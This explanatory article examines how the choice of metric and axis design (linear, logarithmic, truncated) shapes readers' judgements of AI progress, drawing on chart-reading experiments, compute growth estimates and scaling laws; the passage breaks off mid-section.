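# How the choice of metrics and chart design shapes judgements of AI progress

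## What do charts of AI progress measure, and what kinds of axis do they use?

A chart of AI progress is a graph of some quantity related to artificial intelligence, usually with the date along the bottom and a dot for each AI model (a trained system, such as the ones behind chatbots). Researchers, companies, journalists and governments use these charts to judge how fast the technology is improving and where it may stand in a few years. Nobody can measure AI progress directly, so every chart plots a stand-in for it, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's score on a test. The choice of stand-in and the design of the axes both matter a good deal, and progress across the same models can look fast on one chart and slow on another even if both are accurate.

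### Four classes of measure

Inputs are the resources that go into a model: money, chips, electricity, data, staff time and *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI with data to November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for the leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Training costs are growing more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, partly because each dollar buys more calculations than it used to. A chart of training costs therefore has a different slope from a chart of training compute, even for the same models. Other input charts plot *inference compute* (the calculations a trained model uses while answering or carrying out a task) or *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data).

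Most test results come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, usually giving a score from 0 to 100%. Ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons between models, much like chess ratings. Indexes, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combine many benchmarks into one number. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since overtaken them. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

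Task performance refers to the jobs a model can finish. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at around 50 minutes. METR points out that the figure expresses how difficult a task is, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In May 2026 METR warned on its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*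 that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Some charts measure the effects of AI in use, such as revenue, numbers of users and hours saved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of hours saved. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

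A model can score highest on one class of metric and still fall short on another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any models at the time, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Most charts plot a single class of measure, which has long usually been performance. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, criticised such charts for leaving out the data, expert knowledge, computation, human labour and time needed to achieve that performance. One of their examples is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a model must recognise. On a chart of error rate by year, a cluster of attempts after 2014 looks pointless, since those systems made more errors than the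 human level that earlier systems had already reached. The chart doesn't show what else they might have contributed. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted error against power consumption for 22 papers, some specialised chips stood out because no other design beat them on both measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A chart of scores alone would show the gain of about seven points but not that the time per task fell by nearly half.

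### Linear and logarithmic axes

Suppose a developer trains one model a year for four years. The models use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of training compute, and they score 40, 50, 60 and 70% on the same benchmark. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to illustrate most of what happens on real charts. The table gives the height of each compute figure on a chart 10 centimetres tall, drawn in two ways.

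| Year | Compute (units) | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 1,000 | Height on a log axis from 1 to 1,000 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 cm | 3.3 cm | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 cm | 6.7 cm | 60% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 70% |

On a *linear axis*, equal distances represent equal additions. Each centimetre here adds 100 units of compute, so the first three models sit in the bottom centimetre and the fourth is at the top. Compute appears to barely grow for three years and then jump. On a *logarithmic axis*, or log axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, such as tenfold steps. The four dots then form a rising straight line, and growth looks steady.

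Both charts are accurate. The log axis makes it easy to see that compute grew tenfold every year, while the linear axis makes it easy to see that 900 of the 999 units added came in the last year. A log axis has no zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. Whoever makes the chart therefore has to choose a starting value for the axis, and the bottom of the chart does not mean "none".

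People who work with log axes often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), meaning tenfold steps. Epoch AI's dashboard lets the user switch between three ways of stating the same growth in training compute: five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOMs a year. To a newcomer, "0.7 OOMs a year" may sound much slower than "five times a year".

Some charts label the axis with the logarithm of a quantity instead of the quantity itself. Dror Poleg publishes one, based on Epoch AI's data, that tracks the compute used in the largest known training run since 2010. Each unit on the vertical axis is a tenfold increase in the number of calculations. A step from 25 to 26 is therefore a 900% increase in compute, though a reader could easily mistake it for a 4% increase. Poleg explains the units in notes to the chart and adds that a straight line on it means exponential growth.

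### Exponential growth, power laws and S-curves

A quantity shows *exponential growth* when it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period of time. The formula is y = a·bᵗ, where a is the starting amount, b is the yearly factor and t is the number of years. The invented compute series is exponential with b = 10. Its curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply on a linear vertical axis, but it is a straight line on a log vertical axis because log y = log a + t·log b. A steeper line means a larger yearly factor.

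The point where an exponential curve seems to take off on a linear axis has no significance. If the developer trained a fifth model with 10,000 units and redrew the chart to fit it, the fourth model would drop to a tenth of the chart's height, and the curve would seem to take off a year later.

A *power law* has the form y = a·xᵏ, so multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For instance, if every tenfold increase in compute halved a model's error rate, error would follow a power law in compute. On linear axes, the curve would drop steeply and then become nearly flat. It would be a straight line sloping downward if both axes were logarithmic, because log y = log a + k·log x and k is negative here.

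Rising power laws are easy to confuse with exponentials on a linear chart, where both can curve upward. A quantity proportional to the square of the number of years elapsed quadruples between year 1 and year 2 but grows by only 21% between year 10 and year 11. On a chart with a log vertical axis and a linear time axis, its curve steadily flattens, while an exponential is a straight line.

An *S-curve* starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off below a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m the date of the halfway point and k the growth rate at the start. On a linear axis it looks like a stretched S. On a log vertical axis the slow start becomes a straight line, like an exponential, which then bends over until it is flat.

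This makes an S-curve hard to recognise from its early part. The growth rate is k(1 − y/L), so a quantity that is a tenth of the way to its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate, which is very hard to tell from no slowdown in noisy data. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. It had seen no slowing in the data, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences between data points can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling, though a ceiling may still exist.

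Benchmark scores have a fixed maximum of 100%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The next model has almost no room to score higher on either, so the line on a chart of these scores will flatten even if models keep improving.

### Scores against years and scores against compute

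The invented series can be plotted in three more charts. One plots score against year on linear axes and shows a straight line rising ten points a year. Progress looks steady, and because the chart doesn't show compute, the last ten points seem to have come as easily as the first ten.

Plotting score against compute on a linear horizontal axis instead makes progress appear to be slowing. The first three models sit in the left-hand tenth of the chart, rising from 40 to 60%, and a long, shallow line connects them to the fourth model at 70%. The second model gained its ten points with 9 extra units of compute, while the fourth needed 900 extra for the same gain.

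With compute on a log axis, the dots fall into a straight line again, which makes the return on additional compute look dependable. The formula is the same one that produced the discouraging chart, score = 40 + 10·log₁₀(compute), so each ten-point gain still requires a tenfold increase in compute.

All five charts use the same few numbers, so some statements hold whichever chart is used. Compute rose tenfold each year and the score rose ten points, so each further ten points took ten times as much compute. If the pattern continued, a score of 80% would take 10,000 units of compute and a perfect score would take a million. The score could then rise no further, even if compute kept growing. "Progress is accelerating" and "progress is slowing down" cannot be checked until the writer says which quantity is meant, because the compute added each year went up while the points gained per unit of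 compute went down.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scores rose by ten points from the first model to the second, and by ten points again from the third to the fourth. Whether ten points always represents the same amount of ability depends on what kind of numbers the scores are, so readers can't tell from any of the five charts whether the two improvements were equal.

The usual names for these kinds of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A *ratio scale* is an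 interval scale with a true zero, such as weight or distance, so "twice as much" has a meaning. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) recounts a long dispute among statisticians over how far these types should govern data analysis, but the types are good enough for reading a chart.

Compute, money and working hours, at least when counted as calculations, dollars and hours, are on ratio scales, which have a true zero. A log axis suits them because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. The ECI has no true zero. Epoch AI reports growth in compute as a factor but growth in the ECI in points, with the frontier rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Calling a model with 166 points 2.5% more capable than one with 162 makes no more sense than calling 68 degrees Fahrenheit 36% hotter than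 50. Whether equal differences in points represent equal differences in ability depends on the statistical model behind the index.

Benchmark scores measure correct answers on a ratio scale, but they may measure ability only on an ordinal one. A score of 70% means 1.75 times as many correct answers as 40%, but about all one can safely say about ability is that the higher scorer is probably better at that kind of task. In the invented series, correct answers grew by 25%, then 20%, then 17%, which looks like slowing down, while wrong answers fell by 17%, then 20%, then 25%, which looks like speeding up. The scores provide no basis for preferring either calculation as a description of ability.

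Charts of AI progress differ in what their numbers count and in what an equal distance on each axis means. Poleg's chart shows the number of calculations, and each equal step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase. The chart is clear, but it measures what developers put in. A chart of benchmark scores by year shows correct answers on one test. Equal distances up its vertical axis represent equal increases in correct answers, which are not necessarily equal gains in ability.

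## How do linear, logarithmic and cut-off axes affect readers?

Several experiments have tested whether people respond differently to linear and log charts of the same numbers. Most date from 2020, when newspapers and governments published daily charts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, some with linear vertical axes and some with log ones. No published experiment seems to have varied the axes on charts of AI progress, so the evidence comes from epidemics and a few other subjects.

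### Understanding a log axis

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States between 15 February and 18 April 2020. They randomly assigned each person a chart with either a linear or a log vertical axis.

To test comprehension, Romano, Sotis and colleagues asked people shown either a linear or a log chart whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. On a London School of Economics blog, they reported that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the log group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

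A log axis can mislead readers who are asked which of two weeks added more deaths. Suppose total deaths rise from 4,000 to 11,000 in the first week and to 22,000 in the second. The second week added more deaths, 11,000 against 7,000, but the total multiplied by 2.75 in the first week and only doubled in the second. On a log axis with 2 centimetres to each tenfold step, the line climbs 0.9 cm in the first week and 0.6 cm in the second, so readers who pick the week with the steeper line choose the wrong one.

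The researchers then asked a similar question about a made-up disease, "infection Z", so that nobody could rely on what they remembered from the news. The gap widened, and the regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group answered correctly. The two groups were still about equally confident in their answers.

One commenter on the blog post objected that these questions favoured the linear chart because they all concerned changes over about a week, which readers can judge by eye on a linear axis. A question about whether the spread of the disease was slowing might have favoured the log chart. The linear axis also had a mark every 10,000 deaths, while the log axis had none between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule out better results with other questions or a different log chart. They had taken both charts from Worldometer,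 a popular statistics website, to match what people saw.

In one of the seven experiments in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021), 384 people looked at three countries' case counts and ranked the countries by how soon cases would double. People shown a log axis were about as accurate as those shown a linear axis, although the task should be easier on a log axis. There, the country with the steepest line will double soonest, so readers only need to compare slopes. On a linear axis, they have to compare each country's increase with its existing total.

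Many participants may not have known what a log axis does. In another of Ryan and Evers' experiments, with 265 people, only 43% could identify the main feature of a log graph. A quarter couldn't correctly say whether the charts they had just seen were mostly linear or mostly logarithmic.

Many trained scientists also misread logarithmic axes. In a survey of ecologists that Menge and colleagues published in 2018, 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with linear axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two log axes. The survey went to about 8,000 addresses on the Ecological Society of America's mailing list and drew nearly 1,000 responses, according to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's informal account of the project. Results did not differ by age, gender or career stage, and respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them.

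When a journal rejected an earlier version of Menge and colleagues' paper, one of the referees had illustrated its point by misreading the log axes. The referee thought they ran from 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres, a distance far larger than the observable universe, when they ran from 1 to 100 metres.

The survey is limited as evidence about charts of AI progress. Only about one in eight people on the mailing list responded, and they may not be typical ecologists. The researchers also tested graphs with two log axes, so the results don't show how well scientists read the more common kind of AI chart, which has a log vertical axis and a linear date axis.

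### Extending a curve into the future

Readers can misjudge where a curve on a linear axis is going, because people tend to underestimate how large a quantity will become if it keeps multiplying. Psychologists call this tendency *exponential growth bias*. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge AI, Meikle (2018) traces the research back to Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 experiments on forecasts of pollution. Participants saw exponential growth in tables or graphs and had to extend it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and instructions about exponential growth didn't help. Later researchers found the same bias in forecasts of retirement savings, even when they gave people a word problem instead of a graph.

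Meikle gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and in which the number of people infected doubles every day. On day 27, less than 1% of the world's 7.5 billion people have caught it, but seven days later everyone has. On a linear chart tall enough for the whole population, the line would still be almost at the bottom on day 27.

Even a reader who carefully studies the latest part of a curve on a linear axis can badly underestimate future growth by extending it in a straight line. If cases grow by 31% a day, the latest day's increase is about 24% of the current total. Adding that many cases every day for ten days would give 3.4 times the current total, whereas continued growth of 31% a day would give about 15 times.

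Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a log axis, so readers can predict it correctly by extending the line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in which log axes helped people anticipate growth of around 31%. The range of the vertical axis had no effect on their predictions from the log charts. The researchers thought log axes were especially useful early in an epidemic, because they show that a small outbreak is on the same path as a larger one.

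Ryan and Evers found no such advantage. In one experiment, 403 people saw 25 days of cases in an invented country on either a linear or a log chart, and predicted the number of cases one, three, five and ten days ahead. The cases followed an exact exponential formula, so the log chart should have been ideal, but the log group's predictions missed by about 900 cases more on average than the linear group's. In another experiment, 266 people saw real case counts from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, and the log group again made larger errors. Exponential growth bias was common with both kinds of axis. Across the two groups, 72% of predictions for the invented country and 77% for the real ones were too low.

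The evidence that log axes made predictions worse is weaker than it looks, though. Ryan and Evers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the planned tests found no significant difference in either experiment. The larger errors appeared when they changed how they handled extreme answers and analysed all of each person's predictions together. They had sensible reasons, since the original method had left obvious outliers in the data, but a result deserves less trust when researchers change their plan after seeing the data. The direction of the errors also varied, with the log axis leading to more overestimates for the real countries and fewer for the invented one.

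Participants in Romano and colleagues' study overestimated future deaths on average, whereas exponential growth bias would lead people to underestimate them. The chart ended at 39,014 US deaths, and participants predicted the total a week later, on 25 April. The linear group's average prediction was 63,429 and the log group's was 71,250, while the actual total was 54,256. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers also made a statistical forecast and counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the forecast's 95% range, from about 49,200 to 62,600. Roughly 41% of the linear group and 30% of the log group met this standard.

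The shape of the data may explain some of the disagreement. By mid-April, US deaths were no longer growing at a steady exponential rate, so the line on the log chart was bending and readers could not forecast deaths accurately by extending it straight.

Ciccione and colleagues found in 2022 that misjudgement of exponential growth depended partly on whether people pointed to a place on the graph or guessed a number. Guessing a number from a log axis takes an extra step, which is easy to get wrong. The point halfway between the marks for 10,000 and 100,000 represents about 32,000, but people can easily misread it as 55,000. The correct answer to Romano and colleagues' question, 54,256, lies 73% of the way up between those marks. Someone who found exactly the right spot but read the axis as if it were linear would have answered about 76,000, close to the log group's average. Nobody tested this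 explanation. Romano and colleagues suggested instead that the high number at the top of the log axis acted as an anchor and pulled people's guesses upwards.

Together, these experiments suggest that a log axis can help people see where steady exponential growth is heading, but they may still struggle to read values off the chart.

### Worry and support for policies

If a log chart makes growth look gentler, it could also make people less worried and less willing to support strong measures. Romano and colleagues asked people about worry and policy before testing their comprehension, so that the test wouldn't make them think hard about the chart first. They concluded that changing the axis alone can alter policy preferences.

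Their published figures support this much less clearly than they support the effect on comprehension. The table compares the linear group with the log group, before and after adjusting for participants' other answers and characteristics. All rows except reopening show odds ratios. A value above 1 means that the linear group tended to give higher answers than the log group, and a value below 1 means lower answers. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the axis had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

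| Question | Direct comparison | After all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | 1.15 (p = 0.08) | 1.39 (p = 0.04) |
| Support for closing non-essential businesses | 1.04 (p = 0.62) | 0.65 (p = 0.01) |
| Time until businesses should reopen | 2.3 days longer (p = 0.46) | 14.7 days longer (p = 0.04) |
| Likelihood of wearing a mask | 1.00 (p = 0.97) | 0.70 (p = 0.03) |
| Support for a tax to pay for masks | 0.98 (p = 0.78) | 1.36 (p = 0.05) |

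In the direct comparison, the axis made no significant difference to answers to any of the policy questions, and the difference in worry was borderline significant. The policy effects appear only after the adjustments, including those for people's answers to the comprehension questions. People answered these questions after seeing the chart, and their answers depended heavily on the axis.

Adjusting for the infection Z question creates a serious problem because it means comparing people who did equally well on it. Nearly everyone in the linear group answered correctly, but only about one in ten of the log group did, and those few were probably better than average with numbers. The adjusted comparison is then between different kinds of people, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the axis caused the difference. The unadjusted comparison doesn't have this problem, and it gives little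 reason to think that the axis changed anyone's views on policy.

Some of the adjusted results are also hard to explain. The linear group was more worried about the crisis but less supportive of closing businesses. Romano and colleagues suggested that people who expected a long pandemic might think long closures impossible, and might wear masks less often to make them last. Replying to a question on the blog, Sotis acknowledged that some results were unexpected and that the data couldn't test this explanation.

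Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020). They randomly assigned people to see a linear chart of total Canadian cases, a log chart of the same cases, or no chart. Participants then rated their support for the stay-at-home instruction from 0 to 10 and said when they expected the government to let nearly everyone return to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers to both questions.

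Comparison with the group that saw no chart shows that the charts had no measurable effect, so the choice of axis could make little difference. Sevi and colleagues suggested this might be because Canadians had already made up their minds about the pandemic, or had seen so many charts of both kinds that they learned nothing new from another one. Support also had little room to rise, since 54% of respondents had given the maximum score of 10. The experiment didn't test comprehension, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people misread log charts.

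In Ryan and Evers's largest test of attitudes, with 891 participants, people who saw log charts gave lower ratings than those who saw linear charts for future growth, danger, the need for government action and the need for individuals to do more. The effect on growth was nearly twice as large as the effect on danger or government action. In a smaller experiment with 265 people, the average rating for growth on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with a linear axis and 4.5 with a log one. The averages for the need for a strong policy response were much closer, at 5.4 and 5.2.

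The different questions probably explain part of the contrast with Canada. Ryan and Evers showed each person charts for several countries and asked for ratings of each. Most Americans would have had few settled opinions about what a country like Poland should do, so the chart had more influence. Sevi and colleagues asked people about rules they were already living under. Ryan and Evers' results also depended on how they worded the question. The log axis made no difference when they asked whether people planned to wear masks and keep their distance, but it did when they asked, in the larger experiment, whether people would do these things more or less than before.

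A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake. In the larger experiment, the question about growth asked whether the *rate* of growth would rise or fall. A flattening line on a log chart means that the rate is already falling, which is hard to see on a linear chart while the total is still climbing steeply. A difference between two groups doesn't show which group was wrong, although Ryan and Evers' title describes log axes as distorting people's judgements.

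They also tested whether explaining log charts to people would reduce the effect. Half of 739 people watched a video of 1 minute 45 seconds about log charts of the pandemic, and the other half watched a painter explain how to paint a nature scene. Among those who watched the explanation, people shown log charts still rated growth and danger lower than people shown linear charts did, but the difference was smaller. A short explanation therefore seems worth adding to a log chart, though it won't make readers respond as they would to a linear one.

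### Axes that do not start at zero

A chart designer can also change how large a difference looks by cutting off part of the vertical axis. In a bar chart of two benchmark scores, 70% and 72%, the second bar is 3% taller than the first if the axis starts at zero, but twice as tall if it starts at 68%.

In *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2020), Correll, Bertini and Franconeri found that participants recruited online judged the same differences to be larger when the axis started above zero. The effect appeared on line charts as well as bar charts, although many guides to chart design insist on starting at zero only for bars. It persisted even when the designs clearly showed that part of the axis was missing, so readers can apparently notice that an axis is cut off and still overestimate the difference.

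Always showing the full range can make even large effects look small. *Graph Construction* (Witt, 2019) compared axes that only just fitted the data, axes from 0 to 100, and axes that covered about 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the data typically vary. Every effect looked big on the tight axes and small on the full ones. Participants judged the size of an effect best with the intermediate range, which ties the height of the chart to the data's normal variation.

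On a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index with an axis from 160 to 170, the gap between scores of 162 and 166 takes up 40% of the chart's height. With an axis from 0 to 170, it takes up just over 2%. Because the index has no true zero, starting the axis at zero doesn't make the chart less misleading. It would be better to show the gap next to something familiar, such as the usual improvement from one generation of models to the next.

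Benchmark percentages have a true zero, but an axis from 0% to 100% can make important changes near the top hard to see. A rise from 98% to 99% takes up only a hundredth of the axis but halves the number of wrong answers.

### What carries over to charts of AI progress

Meikle's experiments on how people judge AI come closest to a test with AI charts, though they didn't compare linear and log axes. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants tended to underestimate what AI could do, and they rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

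It's also difficult to tell how much of the underestimation comes from a failure to grasp exponential growth. One study in Meikle's dissertation asked when computers would be able to do various tasks, including some they had already done. A person could give a late date because they misjudged exponential growth, or because they didn't know what computers could already do.

The errors in reading axes are the most likely to carry over to charts of AI progress. The log group did even worse on Infection Z, an invented disease, than on real COVID-19 data, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be specific to the pandemic. Readers could make the same mistake with a chart of training compute on a log axis. If compute starts at 1 unit and grows fivefold in one year and fourfold in the next, it rises by 4 units in the first year and 15 in the second, but the line becomes less steep. Many readers would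 probably conclude that less compute was added in the second year.

Exponential growth bias should also carry over, but only to quantities that compound. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, which would mean that four-fifths of the current level was added in the past year. Someone who assumes the same absolute increase in each of the next two years will expect compute to reach 2.6 times its current level, whereas continued fivefold growth would bring it to 25 times. The same correction doesn't apply to benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%.

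The size of the effects is much harder to generalise to charts of AI progress. People who read those charts may know more mathematics than the average online volunteer, though the ecologists' results are a reason not to rely on that. Readers may also have less background knowledge to check a chart against. Most people in 2020 had heard daily reports of Covid cases and deaths, but few know roughly how many calculations a training run takes. The experiments also don't test a log horizontal axis with a linear vertical one, which AI researchers often use to plot scores against cost.

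A striking chart may not change people's opinions about AI, either. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three groups that read about job losses from "transformative AI", forecast to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. If the speed of progress drives opinion, the 2026 group should have been the most alarmed.

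Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs, even when the forecast date moved by more than three decades. They also didn't increase support for universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

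UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024 and that the researchers didn't test whether people found the forecasts credible. Participants may have disbelieved the 2026 date and ignored it. They also read a short text once, so the experiment can't rule out that a chart would be more persuasive, or that seeing many charts over several years would change people's minds.

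Information can move people in an unexpected direction. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports polls that asked participants to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power, before and after reading an argument about the risk. In the first survey, more people lowered their estimate than raised it.

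## Does growth in computing power show growth in capability?

Training compute has risen more steadily, and for longer, than almost any other measure people plot to show AI progress. On a log axis, the points lie close to a straight line. More compute usually produces better models, but how much better depends on many factors that a compute chart leaves out, so readers who take the line to mean that ability is rising at a constant rate may be mistaken.

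### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run in its data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ calculations. The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. For notable AI models of every kind since 2010, including ones for vision and games, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4 times a year. Over a decade, that rate compounds to less than a third as much growth as a fivefold yearly increase.

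Most of the growth in computing power comes from larger budgets. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in computing power, close to the fivefold total, although the match is partly luck because the hardware figure covers only the years since 2023. On these figures, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a log axis.

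Epoch AI has also split this growth by how developers used the money. In an older sample of models going back to 2018, where compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Extra chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to only 3.6, rather than 4.2, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model.

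Training runs can't keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced that growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

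### Effective compute

Developers also find ways to get more out of each calculation. Suppose one year's methods need 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and the next year's need only 20. With this fivefold gain in efficiency, a model trained on 100 units with the newer methods should match one trained on 500 units with the older ones. The newer model's *effective compute*, relative to the older methods, is 500 units.

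Researchers can count chips and hours directly, but they have to infer the efficiency gain in effective compute from how well models perform. Anson Ho describes two ways to do this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One is to pick a level of performance and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date across many AI models.

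Both methods have little data to work with and can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept growing fivefold every month, it would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The more credible estimates that Ho collected still range from about 1.1× to 300× a year once their margins of error are included. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its high figure by averaging the trends at many levels of performance.

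*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that look much more consistent, all between about three- and fourfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms. That is a gain in the efficiency of running models, which may differ from the gain in training efficiency.

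With raw compute growing fivefold a year, Ho's range implies that effective compute grows by a factor of between 10 and 250 a year. After five years, the high estimate would be nearly ten million times the low one, a gap of about seven tenfold steps on a chart with a log axis.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older design. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of the other innovations in the study made little difference, and their effect didn't grow with scale. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that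 help more as developers add compute. The evidence for this is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations and the results from there to 10²³ are extrapolated.

Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. Part of its contribution comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, as such counts usually do.

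Researchers infer efficiency from performance, so a chart of effective compute partly reflects test results. It therefore can't be independent evidence that ability follows from compute.

### How much compute it takes to halve the errors

Language models first learn to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers score the predictions by their *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.105 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 90%, and 0.01 if the probability was 99%.

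Loss falls as a power law in training compute:

L = A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly loss falls. L is only the part of the loss that better models can remove, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers call regularities like this *scaling laws*.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this law to work out how compute affects success on a task. If the loss per token is L, the model gets a typical token right with probability e^(−L). It therefore succeeds on a task that requires T correct tokens in a row with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, the failure rate is approximately LT. For example, with a loss of 0.0001 and a task of 1,000 tokens, LT is 0.1 and the exact failure rate is 9.5%.

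Halving the failure rate therefore means halving the loss. Since loss is proportional to C^(−α), that takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate this at roughly 90 times, using the "Chinchilla" scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, which corresponds to an α of about 0.154.

At fivefold growth a year, a 90-fold increase takes log 90 / log 5, or about 2.8 years. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of 2.5 to 3.2 years. The table starts with a model that fails one task in ten and repeats the calculation for three halvings of that failure rate.

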